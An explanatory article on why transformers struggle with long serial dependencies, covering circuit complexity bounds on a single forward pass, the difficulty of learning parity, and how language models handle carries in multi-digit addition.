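# Long sequential dependencies and the reliability of transformers

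## One pass through a transformer and the limits of its depth

Transformers are the neural networks behind almost all current large language models, which produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Engineers fix the number of processing stages when they design the network, and the model runs through the same stages for every piece of text, whether the question is easy or hard. But many tasks take more sequential steps as they get longer. Someone adding long numbers by hand, following a trail of references or carrying out a plan needs the result of one step before starting the next. This reliance on an earlier result is called a serial dependency.

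Researchers have blamed this mismatch for failures ranging from miscounted bits and dropped carries to AI agents that go wrong on long tasks. Some of these diagnoses rest on proofs and others on experiments, and they do not all identify the same cause. To judge them, we need to know something about what a transformer can compute in a single pass. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources they require, provides a partial answer.

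### From tokens to the next token

Text enters a transformer as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, one after another. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of the theory, describes two parts in each layer.

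The first part of the layer is attention, which moves information between positions. The layer computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from the vector at position i. It scores position j's relevance to position i as sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the keys, and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Position i then receives the weighted average of the values. In language models, this average covers only position i and earlier positions. The second part is a small feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

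A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it yields one token. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, then appends it to the input before the next pass begins.

Within a layer, the computation at position 500 does not need that layer's result at position 499, so a chip can do both at once. The second layer, however, cannot start until the first has finished. An input ten times as long gives each layer ten times as many vectors to process, but the number of layers stays the same. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a limit on how far information can move, which is at most L steps in one pass through a model with L layers.

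### Counting votes and following signs

In principle, a transformer can compute a majority vote in one layer, however many ballots there are. Suppose each token is a ballot, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Attention can give every ballot the same weight, so that the final position receives the average, and the feed-forward part only has to check whether the average exceeds one half.

Now suppose a traveller has directions of a different sort: at each junction, a sign names the junction to go to next. The traveller can't find the third sign without following the second. (Left and right turns would be a poor example, because the final heading depends only on how many of each there are, so counting is enough.) With a helper at every junction, the route can be worked out faster. Each helper asks the one at the next junction where that sign points, and so learns which junction is two hops ahead. Each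 further round of asking doubles the distance, so a route of 1,024 hops takes ten rounds instead of 1,024. But the number of rounds still grows with the route, and no known method works with a fixed number of rounds and a reasonable number of helpers.

So a task that looks serial can have a parallel shortcut. A task needs depth only if every possible method for solving it does, and theorists use circuits to study such claims.

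### Four classes of problems

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that combine bits. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest route through the circuit, and so the number of stages that must follow one another. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists study families with one circuit for each input length n and ask how size and depth grow with n. The three circuit classes below have polynomial size, which means that size grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

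| Class | Gates | Depth | Example problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR, NOT, with any number of inputs | constant | Are two strings of bits identical? |
| TC0 | the same, plus majority gates | constant | Did more than half vote yes? |
| NC1 | AND, OR, NOT, with at most two inputs | proportional to log n | What is the value of a long nested formula such as (a AND (b OR NOT c))? |
| P | any program that runs in polynomial time | no constant or logarithmic limit | What does an arbitrary circuit output, given its wiring and its inputs? |

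The first example illustrates constant depth. A few gates per position compare the two strings bit by bit, and one large AND gate checks that every comparison succeeded. The circuit has about four levels whether the strings have ten bits or ten million. If each gate could take only two inputs, the large AND gate would become a tree of gates, and its depth would grow with the logarithm of the number of inputs. A tree over 1,024 inputs, for example, has ten levels. This is where the logarithm in NC1 comes from.

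Each class in the table contains the one above it. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) states that AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, and that TC0 lies inside NC1 and might equal it. AC0 is strictly smaller because, by an old theorem, no family of AC0 circuits can decide majority votes of every length.

### The upper bound

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one forward pass of a transformer can be computed in TC0. This holds when the number of layers is constant, the context length is at most polynomial in the input length n, and every number in the computation has O(log n) bits of precision.

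The proof translates the network into a circuit piece by piece. In a model whose vectors have a fixed length, each attention score depends on two vectors that together hold c·log₂ n bits, for some constant c. Those bits can take only nᶜ different values, so a circuit can hold a complete lookup table for the score, with one AND gate for each possible value and an OR gate to combine them. The table has polynomial size and constant depth. The feed-forward part handles one vector at a time, so a lookup table covers it too. The weighted average is harder because it adds up numbers from all n positions, which involves counting. Majority gates can do that in constant depth. Each layer therefore needs a constant number of circuit levels, so a network with a constant number of layers becomes a circuit of constant depth.

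If the precision is also constant, the bound tightens to AC0. Attending equally to n positions gives each a weight of 1/n, which takes about log n bits to write down. With a fixed number of bits, this weight rounds to zero once n is large enough, and the model can no longer average over the whole input, the step that needed majority gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta also report that both bounds are essentially tight because, if the vectors may grow polynomially with the input, constant-precision transformers capture all of AC0 and logarithmic-precision transformers capture all of TC0.

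Neither assumption describes a real model exactly. Real models use a fixed number format, but their input length is also limited, and for a context of 256,000 tokens log₂ n is only about 18 bits. Theorists mostly assume logarithmic precision.

The theorem covers a single pass or any constant number of passes, but language models usually run many more before they answer. A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer and can read as it continues. Each token is the output of one full pass and an input to the next. A chain of T tokens therefore links T passes in sequence, and a chain that grows with the input can take a transformer beyond the single-pass bound. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots placed before the answer, carry no content. They add positions where the model can do parallel work, but they hold no intermediate results, and one pass can process all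 of them together.

### How far the bound reaches

Complexity classes describe what happens as the input length n grows without limit. At any single length, a large enough lookup table solves any task at constant depth, so the theorem gives no length at which a particular model must fail. In the signpost example, an ideal transformer that performed one round of doubling per layer could follow a route of about a million hops in 20 layers. A 20-layer model that loses track of the route after 20 hops is failing for a reason other than limited depth, or is at least using a much worse method than its depth allows.

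The classes also describe worst cases. A problem lies outside TC0 if every constant-depth, polynomial-size family of threshold circuits gives wrong answers on some inputs, and those inputs may be rare. For this reason, He and colleagues measure a task by its ceiling, the best accuracy that any circuit of a given constant depth and polynomial size reaches on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. They call a task inherently serial if no such circuit family solves every input, though a single pass could still be right almost always on some of these tasks. A task is average-case serial if the ceiling stays below one by a fixed margin on long inputs, and maximally serial if the ceiling falls to the level of guessing. Even these definitions apply only to "sufficiently large" n, and how large depends on the depth and size of the circuit, so a bigger model may stay accurate on longer inputs.

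### The conjecture behind the impossibility claims

AC0 is provably smaller than TC0, so a constant-precision transformer cannot decide majority votes of every length in one pass. The corresponding limits for logarithmic precision depend on an unproved assumption. Most theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but if the two were equal, constant-depth threshold circuits would exist for every problem in NC1. The argument that one pass cannot evaluate long formulas, or track a long series of swaps (a problem as hard as any in NC1), would then fail. The weaker assumption that TC0 ≠ P, which is also unproved, is enough to show that one pass cannot solve the hardest problems in P.

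*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, July 2026) calls super-polynomial lower bounds for general TC0 circuits "a central open problem". A month later, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed TC0 = P as open, a question that separating TC0 from NC1 would have settled. One reason for the lack of progress is Razborov and Rudich's natural proofs barrier. Many lower-bound proofs find a property that is common among functions in general, easy to test, and absent from every function the weak circuits can compute. A test for such a property would also distinguish random functions from pseudorandom ones, the imitations of randomness on which cryptography relies. TC0 circuits can compute functions that cryptographers believe to be pseudorandom. If that belief is right, no proof of this type can separate TC0 from a larger class.

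Claims from the summer of 2026 about which problems are open need rechecking, because AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory that autumn. As of early December 2026, TC0 ≠ NC1 appears to be still open, though it is less certain than usual to stay open for long. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October, including a proof that randomness adds nothing to what a computer can do with logarithmic memory. None of the 40 has a title about TC0 and NC1. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Both proofs end in a diagonalization, an old technique that should let them evade the natural proofs barrier, according to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). They may not help with TC0 ≠ NC1, however, because algebraic circuits add and multiply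 numbers instead of combining bits, and may be much weaker than Boolean circuits. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow concluded that the result supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes.

### Cannot, did not learn, or slipped

Suppose a model gives the wrong majority for 5,000 ballots. There are three quite different explanations.

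The circuit bounds concern only expressivity, which is whether any setting of the model's weights computes a given function. If none does, more training data cannot help, and the designers have to change the architecture or let the model run more passes.

Learnability is whether training on realistic data finds a suitable setting. Majority lies in TC0, and a single layer of equal attention can solve it in theory, but a model trained on inputs of at most 40 ballots may learn a rule that fails on inputs of 400. Membership in TC0 therefore does not guarantee length generalisation, which means staying correct on inputs longer than those seen in training.

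An execution error is a slip in a procedure that the model has learned and mostly carries out correctly. Small slip rates add up in long tasks. If each of 1,000 steps succeeds with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds about 37% of the time. Yuan and colleagues give a related formula, in which the error after k steps is at most the one-step error multiplied by the kth power of a factor greater than one. Because this is only an upper limit, it allows exponential growth but doesn't prove that any occurs. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes can succeed more than 37% of the time.

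These causes can all produce a similar fall in accuracy as inputs get longer, so telling them apart takes other evidence. If someone can write down weights by hand that solve the task at the lengths in question, expressivity is not the problem. If the model solves the same instance on most attempts but misses it on a few, it has probably learned a workable method and sometimes makes errors in applying it. If the model is reliable up to the length of the longest training example but fails on slightly longer inputs, it has more likely learned the wrong rule.

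## Parity: telling whether the number of ones is odd

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Transformers have trouble learning this function even though some settings of their weights compute it. Parity is therefore a good first case for separating what a model can express from what it learns in training.

One way to work out the parity of 10110 by hand is to start at 0 and switch between 0 and 1 each time the next bit is a one. The running value goes 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, so the parity is 1, which is correct because the string has three ones, an odd number. Flipping any single bit changes the parity, because it adds or removes exactly one 1. For example, changing the last bit to a one gives four ones, and changing the first bit to a zero gives two, so the parity becomes 0 in both cases.

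Theorists measure this kind of dependence with average sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function at a given input is the number of positions where flipping the bit would change the function's value, and average sensitivity is the mean of that number over all 2ⁿ inputs of length n. Parity has average sensitivity n, the highest possible, while a function that returns the first bit has average sensitivity 1. Majority lies in between. With three bits, six of the eight strings split two to one, and flipping either of the two matching bits changes the outcome. No single flip changes the outcome for 000 or 111, so the average is (6 × 2)/8 = 1.5. In long strings, a single flip changes the outcome only when the vote is nearly tied, and the average grows like √n. For 10,000 bits it is about 80, compared with 10,000 for parity.

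### Circuits and hard attention

Parity can be computed without updating a running value one bit at a time, by counting the ones and checking whether the count is odd. A circuit with majority gates can do this in constant depth. For each number j from 1 to the string's length n, it tests whether the string has at least j ones. With three ones, the tests for 1, 2 and 3 output 1 and the rest output 0. Adding the odd-numbered results and subtracting the even-numbered ones gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. With four ones, the same sum is 0. Parity is therefore in TC0. Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in the early 1980s that it is not in AC0, which lacks majority gates.

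Michael Hahn adapted their method to transformers in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019). Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism that run in parallel. The proof covers hard attention, in which a head takes its value from the one position with the highest score instead of averaging over many. Hahn fixes some of the input bits so that the heads in the first layer attend to them whatever the other bits are, and then does the same for the next layer. At the end, many bits are still free, but the output depends on only a constant number of them. Flipping any other free bit changes the parity but not the output, so the model must make mistakes on long enough strings.

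The theorem does not cover softmax attention, the weighted average described earlier, which language models use. For softmax attention, Hahn proved a weaker result. Under certain smoothness assumptions, flipping one of n bits changes the output by at most order 1/n. A model could therefore still be right every time, though with less confidence as n grows. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) nevertheless cites Hahn's theorem as showing that transformers are "provably unable to compute parity regardless of scale", a claim that explicit constructions had already refuted.

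### Two layers are enough, and one is not

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gives weights for a two-layer transformer that computes parity at every length. Let k be the number of ones in an input of length n. In the first layer, equal attention gives every position the average k/n. The position encoding of position i includes i/n, so the feed-forward part can compare the two numbers and mark the position where i = k. The second layer determines whether the marked position is odd or even. One head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones, and the sign of the difference between their outputs gives the parity.

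The model was right on all the test strings, whose lengths ranged from 1 to 1,000, but it was barely confident, as Hahn's bound predicts. The final difference shrinks like 1/n², so at 1,000 bits the probability of the right answer exceeds one half by less than one in a million. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, can restore full confidence, but only without the small constant that programmers add to prevent division by zero. The encoding i/n is also unrealistic, because position i in a language model has no access to later positions, so its encoding cannot depend on the final length n.

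*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity. An older method for proving limits on one-layer transformers splits the input between two parties and shows that they would have to exchange a lot of information. This method fails for parity because one party only needs to send a single bit, the parity of its own share. The new proof uses average sensitivity instead.

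In a one-layer model, only the attention at the last position affects the answer. A head's output there is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both sums with one term for each input position. The last bit affects the query, and so every term, so the proof treats its two values separately. With the last bit fixed, each term depends only on the bit xᵢ at its own position. A term that equals a when xᵢ = 0 and b when xᵢ = 1 can be written as a + (b − a)xᵢ, so the numerator and denominator are both linear functions of the bits, whatever the position encoding.

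The rest of the model combines these fractions by a computation whose size does not grow with n. The Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, which concerns formulas over the real numbers, reduces this computation to a fixed number of tests of whether a polynomial in the bits, also of fixed degree, is positive, negative or zero. Flipping a bit can change the model's answer only if it changes the result of at least one test. By a theorem of Daniel Kane, the sign of a fixed-degree polynomial has average sensitivity of at most √n times a power of log n. Using a fixed number of tests raises this bound by only a constant factor, so it still grows more slowly than the n that parity requires.

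The bound is nearly tight, since one layer can compute majority. It also holds with unlimited precision, but it assumes that the model's width and number of heads stay fixed as n grows. At any one length, a wide enough layer could average the bits and store the right answer for each possible count in its feed-forward part.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues also built a four-layer transformer for parity without the unrealistic features of earlier constructions. It uses softmax attention and no layer normalisation, its position encoding depends only on the position i, and it works whether or not positions can attend to later ones. The early layers give the last position a number that encodes k, the number of ones. A later layer then scores position k higher than every other position, by a margin that grows at least as fast as n⁶, where n is the input length, so position k receives almost all the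 attention. Its encoding contains +1 if k is even and −1 if k is odd. This works only if k is small relative to n, so the model first splits the bits into several interleaved strings, then finds their parities in parallel and combines them.

A transformer of ordinary design can therefore express parity, but the solution is delicate. Its position encoding contains terms of order i¹⁰ at position i, or 10³⁰ at position 1,000, and there is little reason to expect training to find these weights.

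### Why training misses the solution

Chiang and Cholak trained a transformer with the same number of layers and heads, and the same position encoding, as their hand-built solution. It did not learn parity, even when they changed the training settings. They then varied the one weight in the hand-built model that computes k/n. The loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is zero at the correct value of 1 and oscillates rapidly on either side.

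A string with 500 ones shows where such oscillation can come from. If the weight is too large by one part in 500, the model counts 501 ones and gives the wrong answer, but if the error is two parts in 500, it counts 502 and the answer is right again. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss at the current point. On such a bumpy surface, that direction gives almost no information about where the solution is.

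In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved that tiny changes to the weights of any transformer that computes parity cause large changes in its output on long inputs. They code the two answers as +1 and −1, shift all the weights by a small random amount, and take the average squared change in the output. However small the shift, in the limit of long inputs this change is at least the average sensitivity divided by the input length n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the model gets wider. For parity the ratio is n/n = 1, which is the change that would result if the shifted model always output 0, halfway between the two answers. For majority the ratio tends to zero, so the theorem doesn't predict large changes.

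Parity is hard for transformers because attention averages over positions. With n positions, a single bit has an influence of only about 1/n, yet flipping any bit changes the parity. The model therefore has to amplify tiny differences, either with large weights or with layer normalisation that divides by a number close to zero. A small change in the weights then disrupts the amplification.

In Hahn and Rofin's experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, the solutions for parity became steeper as the strings got longer. For the majority and first-bit tasks, the steepness was orders of magnitude lower and barely grew. On 25-bit parity, the loss fell suddenly during training, just as the steepness rose sharply. The averages include only the runs that succeeded, but those runs show that training can find a parity solution at a short, fixed length.

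According to the theorem, a model that deviates even slightly from an exact solution should fail on long enough strings, even if the exact solution would work at every length. The theorem does not specify how long the strings must be. It covers only encoders, in which every position can attend to the whole input, and it describes the loss surface rather than the path training takes across it.

Networks that take more steps on longer inputs do much better. Recurrent networks, which read one bit at a time and update a stored state, learn parity easily and generalise to longer strings. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained a tiny network on 16-bit strings. The network repeatedly updates each position from its neighbours until nothing changes. It made no errors on 1,000 strings of 1,024 bits, or on the single million-bit string Wei tried,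 which took 1,000,001 steps. But Wei trained the network directly on the correct update rule, which helps far more than training on strings and their parities.

### Parities of hidden subsets

A second explanation concerns how much of the input a model must see to learn anything about the answer. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) define a task's globality degree as the smallest number of input positions that carry a non-negligible amount of information about the answer, given how often each token occurs. They conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as inputs get longer.

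Suppose only k of the n bits count towards the parity, and the model has to discover which. If k is at most n/2, the globality degree is k. Knowing k − 1 of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the parity, because the remaining bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A model that has found most of the subset is therefore no more accurate than one that has found none of it, so training cannot build on partial success.

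The parity of the whole string is different because the tally already gives the number of ones. Its globality degree is therefore as low as it can be, and the conjecture predicts no barrier to learning it at a fixed length. The measure also doesn't directly predict performance on longer strings, since it concerns learning at the same length as the training examples. The steep loss surface better explains the difficulty of full parity.

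There are proofs, as well as a conjecture, that parities over hidden subsets are hard to learn. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. A 64-bit string has about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ subsets of 32 bits, and at any setting of the weights the gradient is almost the same for nearly all of them. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, consider subsets whose size grows in proportion to the input length and add a tiny, adversarially chosen error to each gradient. If the training set is exponentially large, any polynomial number of gradient steps leaves the model with essentially the same error as one that always outputs 0. They prove a much lower barrier for polynomially many examples.

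The examples contain enough information to identify the subset. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, can do it from a number of examples proportional to n. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that even a neural network can learn parities if the researcher chooses its starting weights for the purpose. Starting weights also matter for full parity, which is a single function, so the argument about many subsets does not apply to it. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) found that gradient descent learns full parity efficiently in ordinary neural networks when every initial weight is either plus or minus the same fixed value. Adding enough Gaussian noise to those weights prevents this.

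### Learning parity one step at a time

The difficulty largely disappears if the model writes down the running parity after each bit. Each new value depends only on the previous running parity and the next bit, so its sensitivity and globality degree stay at about two however long the string is. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to produce these values one after another, they found little steepness even at lengths of around 300.

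Kim and Suzuki worked out how much such steps help with hidden subsets. Their one-layer transformer computes the parity of k bits by combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, producing k − 1 intermediate results. During training, the model receives the correct earlier results at each step (teacher forcing). With d input bits, slightly more than d² examples (d^(2+ε) for any positive ε) and a single gradient update are then enough to learn the parity if d is large. However, the model is simplified. Its feed-forward part already turns the average of two bits into their parity, so training only has to find which positions to combine.

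They also ran a less idealised version, with 100,000 examples of 64 bits and subsets of up to 32. A model that saw only final answers stopped improving almost at once, and extra layers did not help. Training on the intermediate results as well did not improve the final answer, because errors in the early results spoiled the later ones. The model succeeded once they added either teacher forcing or a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones had become informative.

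*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) proves that written steps exponentially reduce the number of examples needed under mini-batch training, the usual form of gradient descent. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent with teacher forcing can train a one-layer transformer to find the parity of a whole string step by step.

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, compare the two approaches for full parity. For strings of length T and m training examples, they bound the error by

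- 4T · e^(−m/8Σ²) · e^(B₂) with running parities
- 4 · e^(−m/8Σ²) · e^(B_T) without them.

Here Σ describes how much the loss varies between inputs, and B_k is a penalty for the steepness and weight sizes of a hand-built transformer that computes the parity of k bits. B_k also depends on m and, less strongly, on T. Because B_k grows faster than k, the bound for direct answers rises exponentially with the length, while the bound for running parities rises roughly in proportion to the length.

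Both formulas give upper limits on the error of an idealised learner whose solutions are no steeper than the hand-built one, so a high value does not prove that the error is high. The bounds are also loose. For a much easier target, a weighted sum of ten two-bit parities on 20-bit strings, the guarantee becomes informative at 8,192 examples if one of its terms comes from an experiment, but only at about two billion if every term comes from the proof. Training results are more direct evidence of the difficulty. Lintilhac and Shaikh could get training to converge only for functions up to the complexity of those built from five-bit parities, and these took many times longer than simpler ones.

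Even when a model writes out its steps, it may not generalise far beyond its training lengths. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues found that models can overfit to the number of steps seen in training. To prevent this, they hid all but the latest step, so that the model had to apply the same rule each time. After training on strings of up to 30 bits, the model handled strings of 50 to 55 bits, depending on the random seed.

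The model must also carry out each step correctly, because a single error flips the final answer unless another error flips it back. If errors are independent and occur at 0.1% of steps, the final answer after 1,000 steps is right about 57% of the time, not much better than guessing.

### Does limited precision change the diagnosis?

At the lengths researchers have tested, then, transformers fail at parity mainly because they don't learn it. The constant-precision model of transformers suggests a different explanation, because a forward pass in that model is in AC0, and so no setting of the weights computes parity at every length. He and colleagues note that parity is maximally serial in this setting, so even the best model would be right only about half the time on long random strings. This follows from a theorem of Johan Håstad and needs no unproved assumption. With logarithmic precision,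 however, parity is not inherently serial.

Real models use fixed number formats, so the explanation for their failures on parity depends on the length of the string. To find the parity by counting, a model has to distinguish k ones from k + 1. A 16-bit floating-point format with 11 significant bits represents every whole number up to 2,048 exactly, which is enough to separate all the counts in a string of that length. Training fails on much shorter strings, such as the 64-bit inputs in Kim and Suzuki's experiments, while Chiang and Cholak's hand-built weights worked at lengths of up to 1,000. Limited precision is therefore unlikely to explain the failures on short strings.

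Limited numerical precision could become the real obstacle for strings of many thousands of bits. Some models use a 16-bit format with only 8 significant bits, which represents every whole number exactly only up to 256. These models would reach the limit sooner unless they spread the count over several numbers. Written steps help here too. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a constant-precision transformer that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can, if its vectors grow with the logarithm of the input length. For the parity of n bits, the number of gates only has to grow in proportion to n.

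## Carries in addition and multiplication

Parity is an artificial task, but changing one digit of the input can also change the whole answer in ordinary arithmetic. In 9998 + 1 = 9999, no column produces a carry. If the first number is 9999 instead, every column does, and the sum is 10000, which shares no digit with the previous sum.

To add 9999 and 1 on paper, we start on the right. The units give 9 + 1 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The tens give 9 + 0 + 1 = 10, so we again write 0 and carry 1. The same happens in the hundreds and thousands, and the last carry becomes the leading 1. Each column depends on the carry from the column to its right, so the serial dependency spans the whole number.

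Language models normally write the answer from left to right. Here the leading digit is 1 if a carry comes all the way from the units, and 9 if it does not. A model that answers directly must compute the outcome of the whole chain before writing the first digit.

### Addition at constant depth

Chip designers have a way round this wait, called carry-lookahead. It sorts the columns by the sum of their two digits, leaving out any carry that comes in:

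- A sum of 10 or more generates a carry, whatever comes in.
- A sum of exactly 9 propagates a carry, which means that one goes out only if one comes in.
- A sum of 8 or less stops a carry.

Number the columns from 0, starting at the units. Let gᵢ be 1 if column i generates a carry and pᵢ be 1 if it propagates one. The carry into column i is then

cᵢ = OR, over all j < i, of (gⱼ AND pⱼ₊₁ AND … AND pᵢ₋₁).

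A column receives a carry if some column to its right generates one and every column in between propagates it. In 9999 + 1, column 0 generates a carry and columns 1, 2 and 3 propagate it, so the carry into column 4 is c₄ = g₀ AND p₁ AND p₂ AND p₃ = 1.

A circuit can classify all the columns at once, evaluate all the AND terms at once, then combine them with OR gates and add each carry to its column. This takes the same number of stages for four digits as for four thousand, but the circuit gets larger, and two 100-digit numbers need 5,050 AND terms. Addition is therefore in AC0, the class that is too weak to compute parity. The schoolbook procedure makes each column wait for the carry from the one before, but addition doesn't require this.

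The same idea suits attention. The carry into a column depends on the nearest column to its right whose digits do not sum to 9, and a carry arrives only if that column generates one. One layer could bring together the two digits of each column and another could find that nearest column, so a few layers should be enough in principle. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) also places basic arithmetic among the tasks that transformers can solve exactly.

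### Why random tests miss long carries

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 sum to exactly 9, 45 to more and 45 to less. A random column therefore propagates an incoming carry one time in ten, and a given run of k columns does so with probability 10⁻ᵏ. Looking one column to the right determines the carry 90% of the time, looking two columns 99% of the time, and looking three columns 99.9%.

A model that looks three columns ahead and assumes that no carry is coming if all three sum to 9 would get more than 99% of random 20-digit sums entirely right, but it would fail on 9999 + 1. Long carries are rare even in much longer numbers. A random sum of two 1,000-digit numbers contains, on average, only about one run of three or more columns that sum to 9, and a run of ten appears in roughly one such sum in ten million. Testing long carries therefore requires problems designed to contain them.

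### How language models handle carries

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found a shortcut of this kind in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B) that added three-digit numbers without written steps. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a quantity from a model's internal activations, at the point where the model produces the first digit of the answer. In Mistral and Gemma, the probes recovered the middle digit much better than the last digit, on which their accuracy stayed below 24% in every layer. These two models apparently choose the first digit with little information about the units.

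In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens digits add up to 9, so the units digits determine whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. In tests with 100 sums for each carry pattern, Mistral and Gemma usually got the first digit right when the tens digits alone determined whether to carry into the hundreds. They had trouble when the tens digits summed to 9, whether or not the units produced a carry. Llama-3 writes three digits in a single token, so Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit numbers. It had the same trouble when a carry had to cross the hundreds column to reach the first token.

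They describe the models' method as a one-digit lookahead, with a random guess when the lookahead doesn't determine the carry. They calculate that, when adding two numbers, this method gets the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they measured. But the calculation treats all 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely, although 9 is the most common. For random digits the figure should be 95%. Gemma scored 97% to 98%, so it probably does get some information from the units.

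Adding more numbers at once makes the shortcut less reliable. With four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, and a column sum of 7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 or 29 leaves the carry uncertain. Random digits produce one of these sums 30% of the time, so the shortcut would get 85% of the affected digits right. Measured accuracy fell as the researchers increased the count from two numbers to eleven. They did not test larger models, which may look further ahead.

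Bie and colleagues tested larger models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% on long numbers for every model except a version of Gemini that could run code, which still made some errors. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's wrong answers, 87.9% of Claude's and 92.4% of Gemini's.

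One kind of error is misalignment, in which the model shifts one of the numbers sideways before adding. GPT-5 made mostly this error, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokens hold three digits each, so at other lengths the number ends with a shorter token.

The other kind is the close carry error, the most common one for Claude. The model carries from a column whose total, including any incoming carry, is 9, or fails to carry from one whose total is 10. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum have one of these totals. If these errors are independent, a sum with n close carries comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of an error on each close carry. On sums with exactly 15 close carries, the position of the first error roughly followed this formula.

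The errors look like random slips, but a fixed rule that fails on certain combinations of digits would also produce scattered errors, because those combinations occur in scattered places in random numbers. Asking for the same sum many times would help to distinguish the two explanations.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested long carry chains more directly. It gave the open model Olmo-3-7B sums of two, four and six digits, grouped by carry pattern. Surprisingly, the model did best on sums in which a carry passes through every column, with accuracies of 96.8% to 100%. It did worst, at 65.6% to 73.8%, on look-alike sums, whose digits suggest a carry but which contain no long chain.

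Familiarity may explain part of this. Dalton searched the model's public post-training data for the test problems and found only one with four digits, 9999 + 1 = 10000. The easy group may also have contained few different sums, since only 98 of the 128 problems at each length were distinct. Textbook examples of a long carry can be poor tests too, because the model may remember them.

### Writing the answer from the right

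A model that writes the units first doesn't need to look ahead. In 9999 + 1, for example, once the model has written 0 under the units and the tens, it needs the carry from the tens to fill in the hundreds. The tens digits are 9 and 0, which sum to 9, so the 0 written under them shows that a carry came in and another must go out. In general, the two digits of the previous column and the answer digit below them determine the carry. Each new digit of the answer therefore depends on only five earlier digits, however long the numbers are.

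*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, lists reversed digit order and training on detailed written steps among the proposed remedies for arithmetic errors. It also notes that, oddly, models using the usual digit order can get the first digit of an answer right and the last digit wrong. In multiplication, the last digit is easy to compute because it depends only on the last digits of the two factors. The first digit depends on all the digits of both factors, but a rough estimate of the answer's size is usually enough to get it right.

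### Circles inside the models

Interpretability research, which studies what a network computes internally, has mostly not found the schoolbook method. According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), language models represent numbers on a helix and add them somewhat the way hours add on a clock face. On a circle with a period of 10, each unit takes up 36°, so 7 lies at 252° and 5 at 180°. The angles add up to 432°, a full turn plus 72°, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12.

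Adding numbers on a circle with a period of 100 gives the last two digits of the sum. For example, 47 + 55 = 102 lands on 02, where the tens digit already includes the carry from the units, without a separate step to compute it. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Feucht and colleagues found a mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B that is built from circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and that the model also uses this mechanism for months and weekdays.

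Circles might also help to explain the errors around 9 and 10. On a circle with a period of 100, 99 and 00 are only 3.6° apart, yet they differ in both digits. A slightly inaccurate angle would then matter most near the threshold for a carry.

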